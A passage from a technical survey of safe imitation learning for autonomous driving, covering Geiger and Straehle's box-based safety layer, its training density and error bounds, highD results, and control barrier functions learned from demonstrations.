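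The program divides the range of actions into a ten-by-ten grid of boxes and computes $w$ at the centre of each box. If $w$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, changing the action by a distance $r$ changes $w$ by at most $Lr$, so the value at the centre gives an upper bound on $w$ for the whole box. Suppose $L = 4$ and no point of the box is more than 0.5 from the centre. If the action at the centre leaves a clearance of 3 m, then $w = -3$ there and at most $-3 + 4 \times 0.5 = -1$ anywhere in the box, so the whole box is safe. With a clearance of 1.5 m, the bound is $+0.5$, and the program rejects the box even though every action in it may be safe.

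Geiger and Straehle prove that $L = \alpha \max\{1, \beta^T\}$ is always large enough. Here $\alpha$ limits how fast $d$ changes with the state, $\beta$ limits how much one time step can magnify a difference between two states or actions, and $T$ is the number of steps. With $\beta = 1.1$ and $T = 40$, $L$ is about 45 times $\alpha$. This makes the check very cautious, because a box can pass only if its centre has a lot of clearance.

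This version is FAGIL-L. A second version, FAGIL-E, computes $w$ at the four corners of each box. If $w$ is a convex function of the action, its maximum over the box is at a corner, so the whole box is safe if all four corners are.

The layer leaves a proposed action unchanged if it falls in a safe box. Otherwise, the layer moves the action to the nearest safe box, placing it at the same relative position it had in its original box.

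Sometimes no box passes, even though a few single actions would be safe. The car then carries out the next part of the emergency manoeuvre that the program verified and stored one step earlier. The program checked that manoeuvre against every motion the other cars can make, so the rest of it remains safe. A car that starts with a safe action therefore has one at every later step up to the horizon $T$. Fischer and colleagues instead counted lane keeping as always safe, without checking it.

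### Why training needs a probability density

A more obvious layer would move each unsafe proposal to the closest safe action. For example, if the policy chooses only forward acceleration, up to 2 m/s², and everything above 1 m/s² is unsafe, this closest-point projection changes 1.2, 1.4 and 1.9 all to exactly 1.0. If 15% of the proposals are unsafe, the car accelerates at exactly 1.0 m/s² in 15% of cases. No probability density can describe this policy, because a density assigns zero probability to any single value.

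Geiger and Straehle's layer instead shifts the whole box from 1 to 2 onto the box from 0 to 1, so 1.4 becomes 0.4 and 1.9 becomes 0.9. The car now accelerates at about 0.4 m/s² either because the network proposed 0.4 or because it proposed 1.4. If the proposals have density 0.37 at the first value and 0.15 at the second, the final density at 0.4 is their sum, 0.52. In general,

$$\pi(\bar a \mid s) = \sum_{k} \big|\det J_{g_k^{-1}}(\bar a)\big|\; p\big(g_k^{-1}(\bar a) \mid s\big)$$

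where $\bar a$ is the final action, $p$ is the density of the proposals and $g_k$ is the shift that the layer applies to box $k$. The sum covers every box from which a proposal can end up at $\bar a$. The determinant corrects for any stretching or shrinking, and equals 1 when the boxes have the same size.

Training uses this density in two ways. The update needs the gradient of $\log \pi$ to make actions more probable if the classifier rates them as human-like. It also includes an entropy bonus, the average of $-\log \pi$, like the soft reinforcement learning of the previous section. Calculating the bonus from the proposals instead would reward the network for varied unsafe proposals even when they all ended in similar driving.

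The box layer provides a density, but it often changes an action more than safety requires. Projection would turn a proposed acceleration of 1.05 into 1.0, but the box layer turns it into 0.05. It also maps the nearly equal proposals 0.99 and 1.01 to accelerations of 0.99 and 0.01. Geiger and Straehle acknowledge that such jumps may complicate training.

Some training methods also work without the final density. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of training with a closest-point projection, which can be treated as part of the policy or as part of an environment that corrects unsafe actions. They proved that the best achievable value is the same in both cases. For stochastic policies, they also cited an earlier proof that the density of the proposed actions is enough for an unbiased gradient.

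Projection makes learning harder. In the example above, proposals of 1.2 and 1.9 lead to the same acceleration and reward, so the network gets no signal to move from 1.9 towards the safe range. Markgraf and colleagues call this action aliasing. A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. The box layer reduces this problem because 1.2 and 1.9 keep separate targets, but several unsafe boxes can still map to the same safe box.

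### How the error grows with the length of the drive

Geiger and Straehle proved that if the layer is left out of training and added only when the car drives, the car's driving can be much further from the demonstrator's than if it had trained with the layer. Training without the layer would take much less computation, and the car would be just as safe, since the same layer checks every action.

Similarity is measured by comparing the share of time that each driver spends in each state–action pair. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total variation distance between the demonstrator's shares and the imitator's, which is half the sum of their absolute differences. It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two drivers have no state–action pair in common. The demonstrator minimises an unknown cost $c^*$, which depends only on the state and is at most $\lVert c^* \rVert_\infty$ per step.

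If a policy trained with the layer comes within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator, its total cost over $T$ steps differs from the demonstrator's by at most

$$2\varepsilon T \lVert c^* \rVert_\infty.$$

The result holds because the total cost is $T$ times the average cost per step, and the shares that determine this average differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ in total.

Now suppose that the engineer trains without the layer, reaches the same $\varepsilon$, and adds the layer afterwards. The car then visits different states from those in training, so its $\varepsilon$ no longer describes its driving. Geiger and Straehle constructed a case in which the cost differs from the demonstrator's by at least

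$$\iota \min\{\varepsilon T^2,\, T\}\, \lVert c^* \rVert_\infty$$

where $\iota$ is a fixed positive constant. The minimum is there because the difference can never exceed the maximum cost at every step.

The case has four states. In state 1, the demonstrator follows another car at a constant speed and distance, and stays in that state forever. The imitator trained without the layer does almost the same, but at each step it accelerates by mistake with a small probability $\delta$. The mistake takes it to state 2, which is still safe, but its extra speed then carries it into state 3, too close to the car in front. The imitator has learned to recover from state 3, so it soon returns to state 1. It spends nearly all its time where the demonstrator does, and its $\varepsilon$ is small.

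The safety layer prevents the car from going from state 2 to state 3. The only safe action left is to swerve onto the hard shoulder, which is state 4. The imitator never visited state 4 in training and has not learned how to get back, so it stays there until the end of the drive. Without the layer, the same mistake lasted only a few steps.

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $T = 100$ and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the bound for training with the layer is $2 \times 0.001 \times 100 = 0.2$. The quadratic term $\varepsilon T^2$ is 10 before the constant is applied. The proof sets $\delta = \varepsilon/4$, so at each step the car has a 0.00025 chance of starting towards the hard shoulder. If every step away from state 1 costs 1, the expected cost is about 1.25, which is an eighth of the quadratic term but still six times the linear bound. Over 200 steps, the linear bound doubles to 0.4, while the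 cost in the example rises almost fourfold, to 4.9.

The argument is similar to the one behind the $T^2$ bound for behaviour cloning, except that here the safety layer moves the car into the unfamiliar state. A filter also blocked the action that the policy depended on in the decision tree of Kalweit and colleagues.

A constructed example shows that quadratic growth is possible but not that it is common, and other theoretical work has identified conditions under which filtering does not reduce performance. Geiger and Straehle also prove an upper limit of $4\varepsilon T^2 \lVert c^* \rVert_\infty / \nu$, where $\nu$ is the share of time the demonstrator spends in its least-visited state. This limit is of little use for realistic driving. If the demonstrator divides its time equally among 1,000 states, $\nu$ is 0.001 and the limit in the numerical example is 40,000, although the cost cannot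 exceed 100.

The comparison also assumes the same $\varepsilon$ for both methods, but the jumps in the layer could make training with it less accurate, which would reduce the advantage. The theory assumes that the demonstrator never takes an action the layer would change. If people sometimes do, a policy with the layer cannot copy them exactly, and $\varepsilon$ cannot fall to zero however much data there is.

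### The highD test

Geiger and Straehle chose a straight stretch of motorway with about 1,500 recorded trajectories of roughly 20 seconds each and kept 300 for testing. They used log replay, in which the learned policy drives one car while all the others repeat their recorded paths.

They compared their method with plain adversarial imitation, with a version that adds collision penalties, and with plain imitation with the safety layer added only after training. They tested each method with a Gaussian proposal distribution, which has a single peak, and with a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible transformations that can represent several peaks, for instance one for braking and another for moving left.

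The version with penalties follows Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Simulating Emergent Properties of Human Driving Behavior*. They began with a hard constraint that assigned zero probability to collisions, leaving the road and hard braking. To solve the problem, they replaced this constraint with a finite penalty. In their main setting, a car lost 2,000 points for a collision or leaving the road and 1,000 for braking harder than 3 m/s². They trained the policy on 15 minutes of human driving on a Californian highway, then let it drive 100 cars at once. The penalties reduced all three kinds of event but did not eliminate collisions.

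Each cell in the highD results shows the figure for the Gaussian first, then the flow. The displacements are distances from the human driver's position over four seconds, and the last column covers complete drives.

| Method | Mean displacement (m) | Final displacement (m) | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial imitation | 0.47 / 0.44 | 1.32 / 1.22 | 13% / 11% |
| With collision penalties | 0.48 / 0.53 | 1.35 / 1.50 | 22% / 11% |
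| Layer added after training | 0.60 / 0.59 | 1.78 / 1.72 | 0% / 0% |
| FAGIL-L | 0.60 / 0.57 | 1.77 / 1.68 | 0% / 0% |
| FAGIL-E | 0.59 / 0.58 | 1.70 / 1.69 | 0% / 0% |

Every version with the safety layer avoided crashes, while plain imitation crashed or left the road in more than a tenth of drives. The penalties did not help here, and with the Gaussian they came with more crashes, which Geiger and Straehle think may be due to the small dataset.

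The layer also makes the driving less like that of humans. Mean displacement from the human trajectories is about 26–32% higher with FAGIL than with plain imitation, and final displacement is 29–39% higher. Adding the layer after training has nearly the same effect, so most of the increase probably comes from the restriction itself. The layer guards against the worst that other drivers could do, while people usually assume milder behaviour and keep smaller margins.

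Training with the layer reduced mean displacement error by at most 2 cm and final displacement error by at most 8 cm compared with adding it after training. Geiger and Straehle call this a hint in favour of their theory but admit that the gap is narrow. Four seconds is also a short horizon for detecting an error that grows with the square of the horizon. The result neither confirms nor refutes the quadratic theorem, and it gives little reason to use the more computationally demanding training on this road.

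### Conditions behind the zero crash rate

The crash count alone is weak evidence. Even if all 300 test drives ended safely, the true crash rate could be as high as about 1%. The proof supports a stronger claim, but only if its assumptions hold.

Geiger and Straehle removed all starting states that were already unsafe by their own standard, for every method. The guarantee requires this because it ensures only that a car with a safe action will keep having one. But the removed states came from real traffic with human drivers, and a car on the road would have to handle them. Such states can also arise during a drive if another driver exceeds the assumed limits.

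The simulation also dropped other vehicles once they were behind the ego vehicle. This is partly because a driver is usually not to blame for being hit from behind, and because most starting states would be unsafe if the cars behind might ram the ego vehicle on purpose. In addition, cars replayed from logs cannot brake when the ego vehicle slows down more than the human driver did. However, the main fallback is emergency braking, and a following car matters most when the ego vehicle brakes hard. The check also ignores a faster car approaching from behind in the next lane, so it could approve an evasive move into that car's path. The rule-based lane-change filters in the previous section, by contrast, required enough distance to that car.

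The proof assumes maximum speeds and accelerations in both directions for the remaining cars. Tight limits make the rectangles small and leave the ego vehicle more actions, but the guarantee doesn't cover a driver who swerves harder than the limit. Wide limits cover more drivers but can leave the ego vehicle almost no actions. The recorded drivers were never trying to cause a crash, so the test provides little evidence about whether the limits were right.

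Only FAGIL-L strictly met the conditions of its theorem. FAGIL-E needs a convex safety cost, but the safety cost of driving around an obstacle is not convex. Passing a stopped car on the left and on the right can both be safe, while the action halfway between would hit the car. Small boxes make such a case less likely but don't rule it out. Geiger and Straehle conjecture that they could extend the theorem to their setting.

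The stored fallback also complicates training because it provides a single action instead of a box, so the density formula doesn't apply at that step. Geiger and Straehle expect this to happen too rarely to matter and leave a rigorous treatment to later work.

In 2022, computing one set of safe actions took about 1.5 seconds on an ordinary processor, too slow for a car that makes ten decisions a second. Geiger and Straehle expected parallel computation to reduce this time substantially. The grid also suits only simple actions, because ten divisions per dimension give 100 boxes for two accelerations but 10,000 for an action with four components. A hierarchical design, such as *SHAIL* (Jamgochian, Buehrle and colleagues, 2022) for urban roads, uses learning for higher-level decisions and leaves the detailed control to other programs.

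### Filters and training in later work

Evidence from robot arms suggests that adding a filter after training can do far more damage than it did on highD. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) trained policies on 200 human demonstrations for each of three handling tasks, then added a moving obstacle in simulation. Without a filter, the arm completed 91% of the tasks on average, but unsafely. A filter based on a control barrier function steered the arm away from the obstacle and into positions not in the demonstrations, and success fell to 4%. A filter that only slowed or stopped the arm along its intended path kept success at 69–72%.

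Braking along the intended path would help a car less than it helps a robot arm. An arm that pauses halfway is still in a familiar position, and Römer and colleagues left speed out of the policy's inputs so that a pause would not make them unusual. When a car brakes, the traffic around it keeps moving, and the gaps and relative speeds soon differ from those in the recordings.

Another approach is to add the missing experience to the data before training. *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection* (2025) describes a method that disturbs the expert during the demonstrations to push the system towards danger, so that the data include recoveries. In the four-state example, a demonstrator pushed onto the hard shoulder would have shown the imitator how to get back. The method can also be combined with a filter.

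Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, use the filter to train the network but not when it drives. After each imitation step, they run up to eight further steps that pull the network's actions towards the nearest safe ones. They tested this on a simulated racing car, alone on the track, using a simulated expert and collecting data with DAgger. They counted a drive as a violation if the car strayed too far from the centre line or pointed the wrong way.

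Plain imitation led to violations in 15.3% of drives and the new method in 1.0%, with nearly the same lap times. Copying an expert whose actions the filter had already corrected still led to violations in 6.7% of drives, so safe examples alone did not produce a safe policy. The best penalty setting had a violation rate of 5.8%. Making the penalty weight 100 times larger raised the rate to 20.7%, which makes the poor result of the penalties on highD less surprising.

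To find the source of the gain, Cao and Borrelli then trained new policies by plain imitation on data from earlier runs. Policies trained on data from a run with the safety steps had violations in 3.6% of drives, compared with 31% for policies trained on data from a plain run. The safety steps had changed which states the car visited while it was learning, and therefore which states the expert labelled. Training with a filter can matter a great deal, for much the reason that Geiger and Straehle give, although this experiment used a lone racing car and did not test driving in traffic. The safety proof covers only the states in the training data and rests on conditions that the racing task did not meet, so Cao and Borrelli still consider a filter at run time a sensible fallback.

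## Barrier functions in learning from driving demonstrations

Geiger and Straehle's program tests an action by working through emergency manoeuvres against every motion the other cars could make. A control barrier function replaces that search with one inequality, which a program can evaluate from the current state and the proposed action. The function, written $h$, is positive in states that count as safe, zero at their edge and negative beyond it. The car may let $h$ fall, but only slowly when little of it is left:

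$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

Here $\alpha$ is a positive constant. If $h$ decreases as fast as the inequality allows, it follows $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which approaches zero but never reaches it. A car that starts with $h \ge 0$ and always obeys the inequality therefore keeps $h \ge 0$.

Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer introduced control barrier functions in 2007. In 2014 Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada applied them to adaptive cruise control, which is also the easiest example to understand.

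### The barrier condition in car following

Let $h = g - 1.5v$, where $g$ is the gap in metres and $v$ the ego speed in metres per second. Then $h \ge 0$ means that the ego vehicle stays at least 1.5 seconds behind the car in front. The gap changes at the rate $v_f - v$, where $v_f$ is the speed of the car in front, and the ego speed changes at the rate $a$. So $dh/dt = v_f - v - 1.5a$, and the condition becomes a limit on acceleration:

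$$a \le \frac{v_f - v + \alpha h}{1.5}$$

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 20 m/s behind a car at 15 m/s, with $\alpha = 0.5$. With a gap of 40 m, $h = 10$ and the limit is $(-5 + 5)/1.5 = 0$, so the ego vehicle may hold its speed but not accelerate. With a gap of 34 m, $h = 4$ and the limit is $(-5 + 2)/1.5 = -2$, so it must brake at 2 m/s² or more. If a learned policy outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s² in the first state, a safety filter reduces it to zero. If the policy outputs braking of 3 m/s² in the second state, the filter does not change it.

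The constant $\alpha$ determines how early the braking starts. At 34 m, $\alpha = 0.2$ would require braking at 2.8 m/s², while $\alpha = 1$ would require only 0.7 m/s².

The guarantee assumes that the car can always brake as hard as the inequality requires. Suppose the car in front is parked and the ego vehicle is 34 m away, travelling at 20 m/s. The value of $h$ is still 4, but the limit is now $(-20 + 2)/1.5 = -12$ m/s². A car that can brake at no more than 5 m/s² hits the parked car at 7.7 m/s even with full braking. It needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it was already outside the safe set even though the barrier was positive.

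In *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020) therefore call a barrier valid only if, in every state in its region, some action within the vehicle's limits satisfies the inequality. The 1.5-second rule fails this test because at $h = 0$ it requires braking at $(v - v_f)/1.5$, which exceeds 5 m/s² when the ego vehicle closes in at more than 7.5 m/s. For a parked obstacle, $h = g - v^2/(2b)$ is valid because at $h = 0$ it requires braking at exactly $b$, the car's maximum. For a moving car in front, a valid barrier needs an assumption about how hard that car may brake, just as the safe set did.

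Showing that $h$ is valid is thus harder than writing down a plausible candidate. Some learning methods use a barrier written by an engineer. Others learn one from demonstrations or build one from constraints inferred from demonstrations, which a later section covers. The methods also differ in whether the barrier restricts the car on the road or only influences its training.

### Barriers that act only in training

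The weakest way to use a barrier function is as a penalty in the training loss. In *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving*, Acerbo, Alirezaei and colleagues (2021) recorded a person driving a Toyota Prius for about half an hour on 29 km of highway-like road. They removed lane changes, cut-ins and stretches with no car in front, which left lane keeping and car following.

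Their network receives the lane boundaries, the two speeds and the gap, and outputs a planned path as a smooth curve defined by a few control points. Such a curve always lies within the smallest convex shape that contains its control points, so limits on a few points can restrict the whole path. The training loss adds a cost to the usual imitation error when a point approaches the edge of the lane or the predicted position of the car in front:

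$$1000 \cdot \ln(1 + e^{z})$$

where $z$ is the distance in metres by which the point exceeds the limit. A point 5 m short of the limit costs about 7, one on the limit 693, and one 5 m beyond it about 5,000. Despite the name "barrier function", nothing here restricts the rate at which the car approaches danger. It is a penalty, though one so steep that it outweighs most imitation errors.

Acerbo and colleagues apply the cost only to the recorded states used to train the network, although they describe the constraints as formally guaranteed. In any other state, the path stays within the limits only if the network generalises well, and no program checks the path before the car follows it.

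In a simulated copy of the recorded road, a plain behaviour clone drifted out of its lane after a few seconds, while the network trained with the extra penalty stayed inside. Acerbo and colleagues then tested both on a simulated bend, behind a car travelling at a constant speed between 25 and 32 m/s. They stopped a drive when the ego vehicle left its lane or came within one second of a collision at the current speeds. The network trained with the penalty generally got further and finished some drives that the clone could not, but it still broke a limit in three scenarios, all with the car in front near the bottom of its speed range. The test was mild because the car in front never braked, and it gives no collision rate.

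A second approach puts the barrier into the reward. Li, Wagner and Wang (2021), in *Safety-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Highway Autonomous Driving*, start from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a form of adversarial imitation whose classifier also yields a reward function. Their version, S-AIRL, adds three steps:

1. A control barrier function, together with a model of how the car moves, guides the training of a safety critic. This is a network that estimates how likely the car is to stay safe after a given action in a given state.
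2. The classifier uses the critic's estimate when it separates the policy's driving from the demonstrations.
3. An extra term in the classifier's loss discourages it from giving high rewards to risky actions.

Ordinary AIRL can learn how much safety matters only from the demonstrations, and careful driving contains few dangerous moments. The critic addresses this shortage by also using the barrier function and the model of the car.

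Li's project page, *safe adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (S-AIRL)*, describes the test in a highway simulator, where rule-based models control the surrounding cars, which react to the ego vehicle. S-AIRL had 32.6% fewer collisions than AIRL and imitated the demonstrations equally well. This reduction is relative, so a policy that crashed in 30 of 100 drives would still crash in about 20. The barrier affects the policy only through the reward, so the policy can still take an action that violates the barrier.

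A barrier can also act on the policy directly. *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function* (Yang, Chen and Gombolay, 2022) does this with a barrier learned as a neural network. It treats all demonstrated states as safe. To avoid the need for unsafe demonstrations, a program generates 1,024 unsafe states, in which the car is closer to an obstacle than a set threshold. The network learns to output positive values for safe states and negative values for unsafe ones. The policy, already trained by AIRL, then continues training with a second loss that penalizes every action that lowers $h$ too fast.

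In a simulated car among moving obstacles, the collision rate fell from 0.58 to 0.49 with eight obstacles and from 1.00 to 0.80 with sixteen. The drop with eight obstacles is about the size of the standard deviation reported for each rate. The car reached its goal about as often as before. Yang and colleagues attribute the remaining collisions to the trade-off between safety and reaching the goal, and suggest a run-time shield as a next step. This trade-off is common when safety is encouraged through a penalty.

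### A learned barrier as a run-time shield

Two years later, the same group, with more collaborators, published *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Their method, SECURE, still learns the barrier from safe and nearly dangerous states, but it leaves the AIRL policy unchanged and uses the barrier as a shield that checks every action while the car drives.

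At each step the program draws a batch of actions from the policy. It predicts the next state for each action with a known model of the car and its surroundings, and keeps the actions that satisfy the barrier condition. If enough actions pass, the program averages them, since the average represents the policy's output better than a random pick. The average of two safe actions can be unsafe, as when one steers left of an obstacle and the other right, so the program tests the average too. If the average fails, the car takes the safe action closest to it.

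Sometimes the policy concentrates so heavily around an unsafe action that hardly any actions in the batch pass the safety check. The program then samples actions from the whole range, finds the direction in which the unsafe ones lie, and widens the policy's distribution both ways along that axis, so that it produces more actions that point away from the danger.

In the driving test, a simulated car had to cross an area with 16 other cars moving at random. For demonstrations, the researchers used simulated drives and removed every trajectory with a collision.

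| Method | Reached the goal | Dangerous rate |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 17.9% | 65.7% |
| AIRL | 46.8% | 75.4% |
| SECURE | 49.2% | 4.2% |

The shield removed most of the danger without reducing how often the car reached its goal. A separate comparison suggests that run-time enforcement was responsible for the improvement. When Yang and colleagues trained the barrier and the policy together and drove without a shield, the dangerous rate was 77.7%, compared with 3.3% for SECURE. They attributed the higher rate to the policy having to adapt to a barrier that kept changing.

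The search for safe actions matters as much as the barrier. Removing the widening step raised the dangerous rate by 68 percentage points, to nearly the rate without a shield. A shield can only choose among the safe actions it finds, and the AIRL policy produced few.

The remaining 4.2% has several possible causes. The learned barrier can misclassify states. In a simpler task with a known correct barrier, a network trained on 1,600 correctly labelled states classified 4.1% of unsafe states as safe. The barrier can also classify every labelled state correctly and still be invalid. In the driving test, distance alone decided which states counted as nearly dangerous, so no state was marked dangerous on the grounds that a distant car was going too fast to stop. Training also did not require a safe action to exist wherever $h$ is positive, and the parked car example above shows what happens when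 there is none.

Yang and colleagues also report strong performance when up to half the labels were wrong. If there are equal numbers of safe and unsafe states, labels that are wrong half the time contain no information, so it is hard to attribute the barrier's accuracy to the labels. In the driving test, performance also remained strong with 1% of the data, or about 20 states. The task may need little more than a rough estimate of distance.

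The SECURE paper claims empirical assurance, not an absolute guarantee. It also notes that in real driving, collecting nearly dangerous states could put people at risk, and a good model of how the surroundings will move is hard to obtain. Its human demonstrations used robot arms, in tasks such as cutting food and serving coffee near a person.

### A barrier inside the classifier

In July 2026 Vishwakarma, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation*, did away with the safety labels. They require the classifier of adversarial imitation to have the form of a barrier condition, written for single time steps:

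$$D(s, s') = h(s') - h(s) + \alpha h(s)$$

The score depends on a state $s$ and the next state $s'$, so the demonstrations do not need to include the driver's actions. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a step that lowers $h$ from 4 to 3 scores $3 - 4 + 2 = +1$, and one that lowers it from 4 to 1 scores $-1$.

As in other adversarial imitation methods, the learner trains in a simulator with the score as its reward, while the program adjusts $h$ so that demonstrated steps score high and the learner's steps score low. Extra terms in the training objective push $h$ above zero in demonstrated states and below zero in the learner's states, and keep it from changing too steeply.

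The method treats everything the demonstrator did as safe and everything the learner did as unsafe. Much of what the learner does is unusual but not unsafe, so the barrier may rule out safe driving that nobody demonstrated. Vishwakarma and colleagues list this as a limitation when the demonstrations cover a narrow range of strategies.

The barrier was added to three existing methods. GAIL (the original adversarial imitation method) and AIRL each train a policy. MPAIL instead uses a planner, which simulates 512 candidate control sequences a few steps ahead and scores them with the learned reward. The simulated test used a maze with a wall that was absent in training, and the demonstrations came from a program trained by reinforcement learning. In the physical test, a one-tenth-scale car had to get past stationary obstacles in a room where cameras measured every position precisely. The demonstrations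 for this test came from the same kind of car driving in an empty room.

| Method | Collisions in the maze | Collisions of the model car | Model car reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 20.5% | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GAIL with barrier | 0% | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| MPAIL | 12.3% | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MPAIL with barrier | 0% | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| AIRL | 0% | | |
| AIRL with barrier | 0% | | |

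The low collision count for GAIL with the barrier is little evidence of useful driving, since the car almost never arrived. The planner with the barrier did much better, although 20 drives without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%. Without the barrier, AIRL had no collisions in the maze, and it collected more reward and had fewer violations during training than AIRL with the barrier. The barrier versions also used a different training loss and learned from stored past driving, so the gains for GAIL and MPAIL may not be due to the barrier alone.

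Neither the trained policy nor the planner rejects an action at run time for violating the barrier condition. The policy does not evaluate the barrier while driving. The planner uses the barrier score as a cost for each candidate path, so the barrier influences every decision, but other parts of the path's score can outweigh it.

The barrier $h$ is also limited by its inputs, which are the car's position and whether an obstacle occupies the spot directly beneath the car. Demonstrated states are never on top of an obstacle, so the second input probably helps the barrier generalise to new walls. But speed is not an input, so $h$ has the same value whether the car is approaching a wall slowly or quickly, and only the planner's look-ahead distinguishes the two cases. This hardly matters for a model car with a top speed of about 1 m/s. On a motorway, where stopping takes tens of metres, omitting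 speed would leave out most of what the safe set depends on.

### When a barrier holds between the recorded states

All the learned barriers so far are based on a finite number of states, but a car also passes through the states in between. Robey and colleagues derived conditions under which a barrier learned from demonstrations is also valid in those states.

They draw a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around every recorded state and join the balls into one region. A program then samples points in a thin layer around this region and labels them unsafe, simply because no demonstration went there. The barrier is the smoothest function that meets three requirements:

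1. $h$ is clearly positive at the recorded states, except those near the edge of the region.
2. $h$ is clearly negative at the sampled points in the layer.
3. At every recorded state, the demonstrator's own action satisfies the barrier condition with a margin $\gamma$ to spare.

The third requirement solves the braking problem. The method does not have to calculate whether the car could brake hard enough, because the demonstrator has just braked that hard.

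To extend the condition to nearby states, let $q = dh/dt + \alpha h$, so that the condition is $q \ge 0$. If $q$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, then anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of a recorded state

$$q \ge \gamma - L\varepsilon$$

which is at least zero if $\varepsilon \le \gamma / L$. The argument resembles the one that let Geiger and Straehle check a whole box of actions from its centre, except that here the points to cover are states. It needs densely spaced recordings, a bound on how steeply $h$ and its slope change, and known dynamics, because the program has to calculate $dh/dt$.

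The car-following example shows how close together the recorded states have to be. Under the rule, an ego car travelling at 20 m/s, 34 m behind a car at 15 m/s, had to brake at 2 m/s² or more. A driver who brakes at 2.4 m/s² leaves a margin of $\gamma = 0.6$. With that action held fixed, $q$ changes by 0.5 for each metre of gap, by 1.75 for each m/s of ego speed and by 1 for each m/s of the other car's speed, which together give $L \approx 2.1$. The same braking is therefore guaranteed to be enough only in states within about 0.3 of the recorded one, if a metre and a metre per second each count as one unit.

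At this density, covering a 50 m range of gaps and a 20 m/s range for each of the two speeds takes roughly half a million recorded states. Adding another car's gap and speed raises the number to nearly 5 billion, even with the same spacing. Robey and colleagues acknowledge this exponential growth but note that demonstrations concentrate on the small part of the state space where sensible driving happens.

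The smoothness requirement may also leave the outermost recorded states outside the certified region, because a function that can't change steeply needs room to fall from clearly positive to clearly negative. A barrier learned from careful drivers is then more conservative than the drivers' own behavior. Robey and colleagues advise demonstrators to show how to move away from danger, since such actions raise $h$ and leave a larger margin, but ordinary motorway recordings contain few such actions.

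They checked every condition in an example with two state variables. They also trained neural-network barriers for two simulated aircraft on a collision course, once with a simulated expert and once with people steering both aircraft in a video game. Both barriers kept the aircraft apart for every starting position tested. But for neural networks, they knew of no general way to bound how fast the slope of $h$ changes except by sampling it after training, which can miss the place where the slope changes fastest. Vishwakarma and colleagues cite the same covering argument to support their classifier, but the term meant to keep their $h$ from changing steeply is an average over training examples, so it does not bound the steepness everywhere.

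Known dynamics is a strong assumption in traffic, because the dynamics include what other drivers will do. The aircraft test avoided this problem because one controller steered both aircraft. In *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021) relaxed the assumption by using a model of the dynamics and an estimate of the car's state from camera images, each with a known maximum error. The barrier condition must then hold with an extra margin for each error. If the camera can misjudge the gap in the example by 2 m, the margin is 1 m/s and the required braking rises from 2 to 2.7 m/s². They tested the method on camera images in the driving simulator CARLA.

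## Demonstrations that break one of the safety rules

A pair of safety rules works only if every state allows at least one action that satisfies both, as a valid control barrier function also requires. Fischer and colleagues ensured this by treating lane keeping as always safe. *Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (Andrews, Carpentier and Sathya, June 2026) studies what to do when no such action exists. In its driving example, one rule limits how hard the car can accelerate or brake, and the other requires it to stop before reaching a pedestrian. If the pedestrian appears late, the driver can stop in time only by braking harder than the first rule allows.

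### A late detection in numbers

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 12 m/s when a pedestrian steps out 12 m ahead, and there is no room to swerve. Stopping from speed $v$ within distance $d$ takes constant braking of at least $v^2/(2d)$, here $144/24 = 6$ m/s². The brakes can deliver 8 m/s², but an engineer has capped braking at 4 m/s² to protect the passengers. Under the cap the car needs 18 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at 6.9 m/s. No action can both respect the cap and avoid the collision, so the two constraints are called infeasible.

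A recorded driver who brakes at 7 m/s² in this state stops after 10.3 m. Discarding recordings that break the braking cap would remove those in which the driver had to brake hardest, and recordings of nearly dangerous situations are already scarce. The policy would then have to learn emergency braking from ordinary driving. Reducing the recorded braking to 4 m/s² would be worse, since it would teach the policy to hit the pedestrian. Removing unsafe candidates before using a learned score to choose one, as the planner DriveIRL does, leaves no candidates if they all break a rule.

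Andrews and colleagues keep the recording and decide during training which rule gives way.

### What an ordinary augmented Lagrangian method does

Let $\hat u(\xi_k)$ be the policy's action in recorded state $\xi_k$ and $u_k^*$ the demonstrator's. The objective is that of behaviour cloning, here with a squared error and a regularization term $r$:

$$f(\hat u) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \lVert \hat u(\xi_k) - u_k^* \rVert^2 + r(\hat u)$$

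The policy must also satisfy the acceleration limit, $c_A(\hat u) \le 0$, and the pedestrian rule, $c_B(\hat u) \le 0$. In the example, $c_A = b - 4$ and $c_B = 6 - b$, where $b$ is the braking.

The augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from 1969, alternates between two steps. It first trains the policy with a penalty for each rule:

$$\hat u \leftarrow \arg\min_{\hat u}\ f(\hat u) + \sum_{j \in \{A,B\}} \frac{1}{2\gamma_j} \max\big(0,\ \lambda_j + \gamma_j c_j(\hat u)\big)^2$$

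It then updates the multipliers $\lambda_j$, which determine how strongly each rule pushes on the policy:

$$\lambda_j \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda_j + \gamma_j c_j(\hat u)\big)$$

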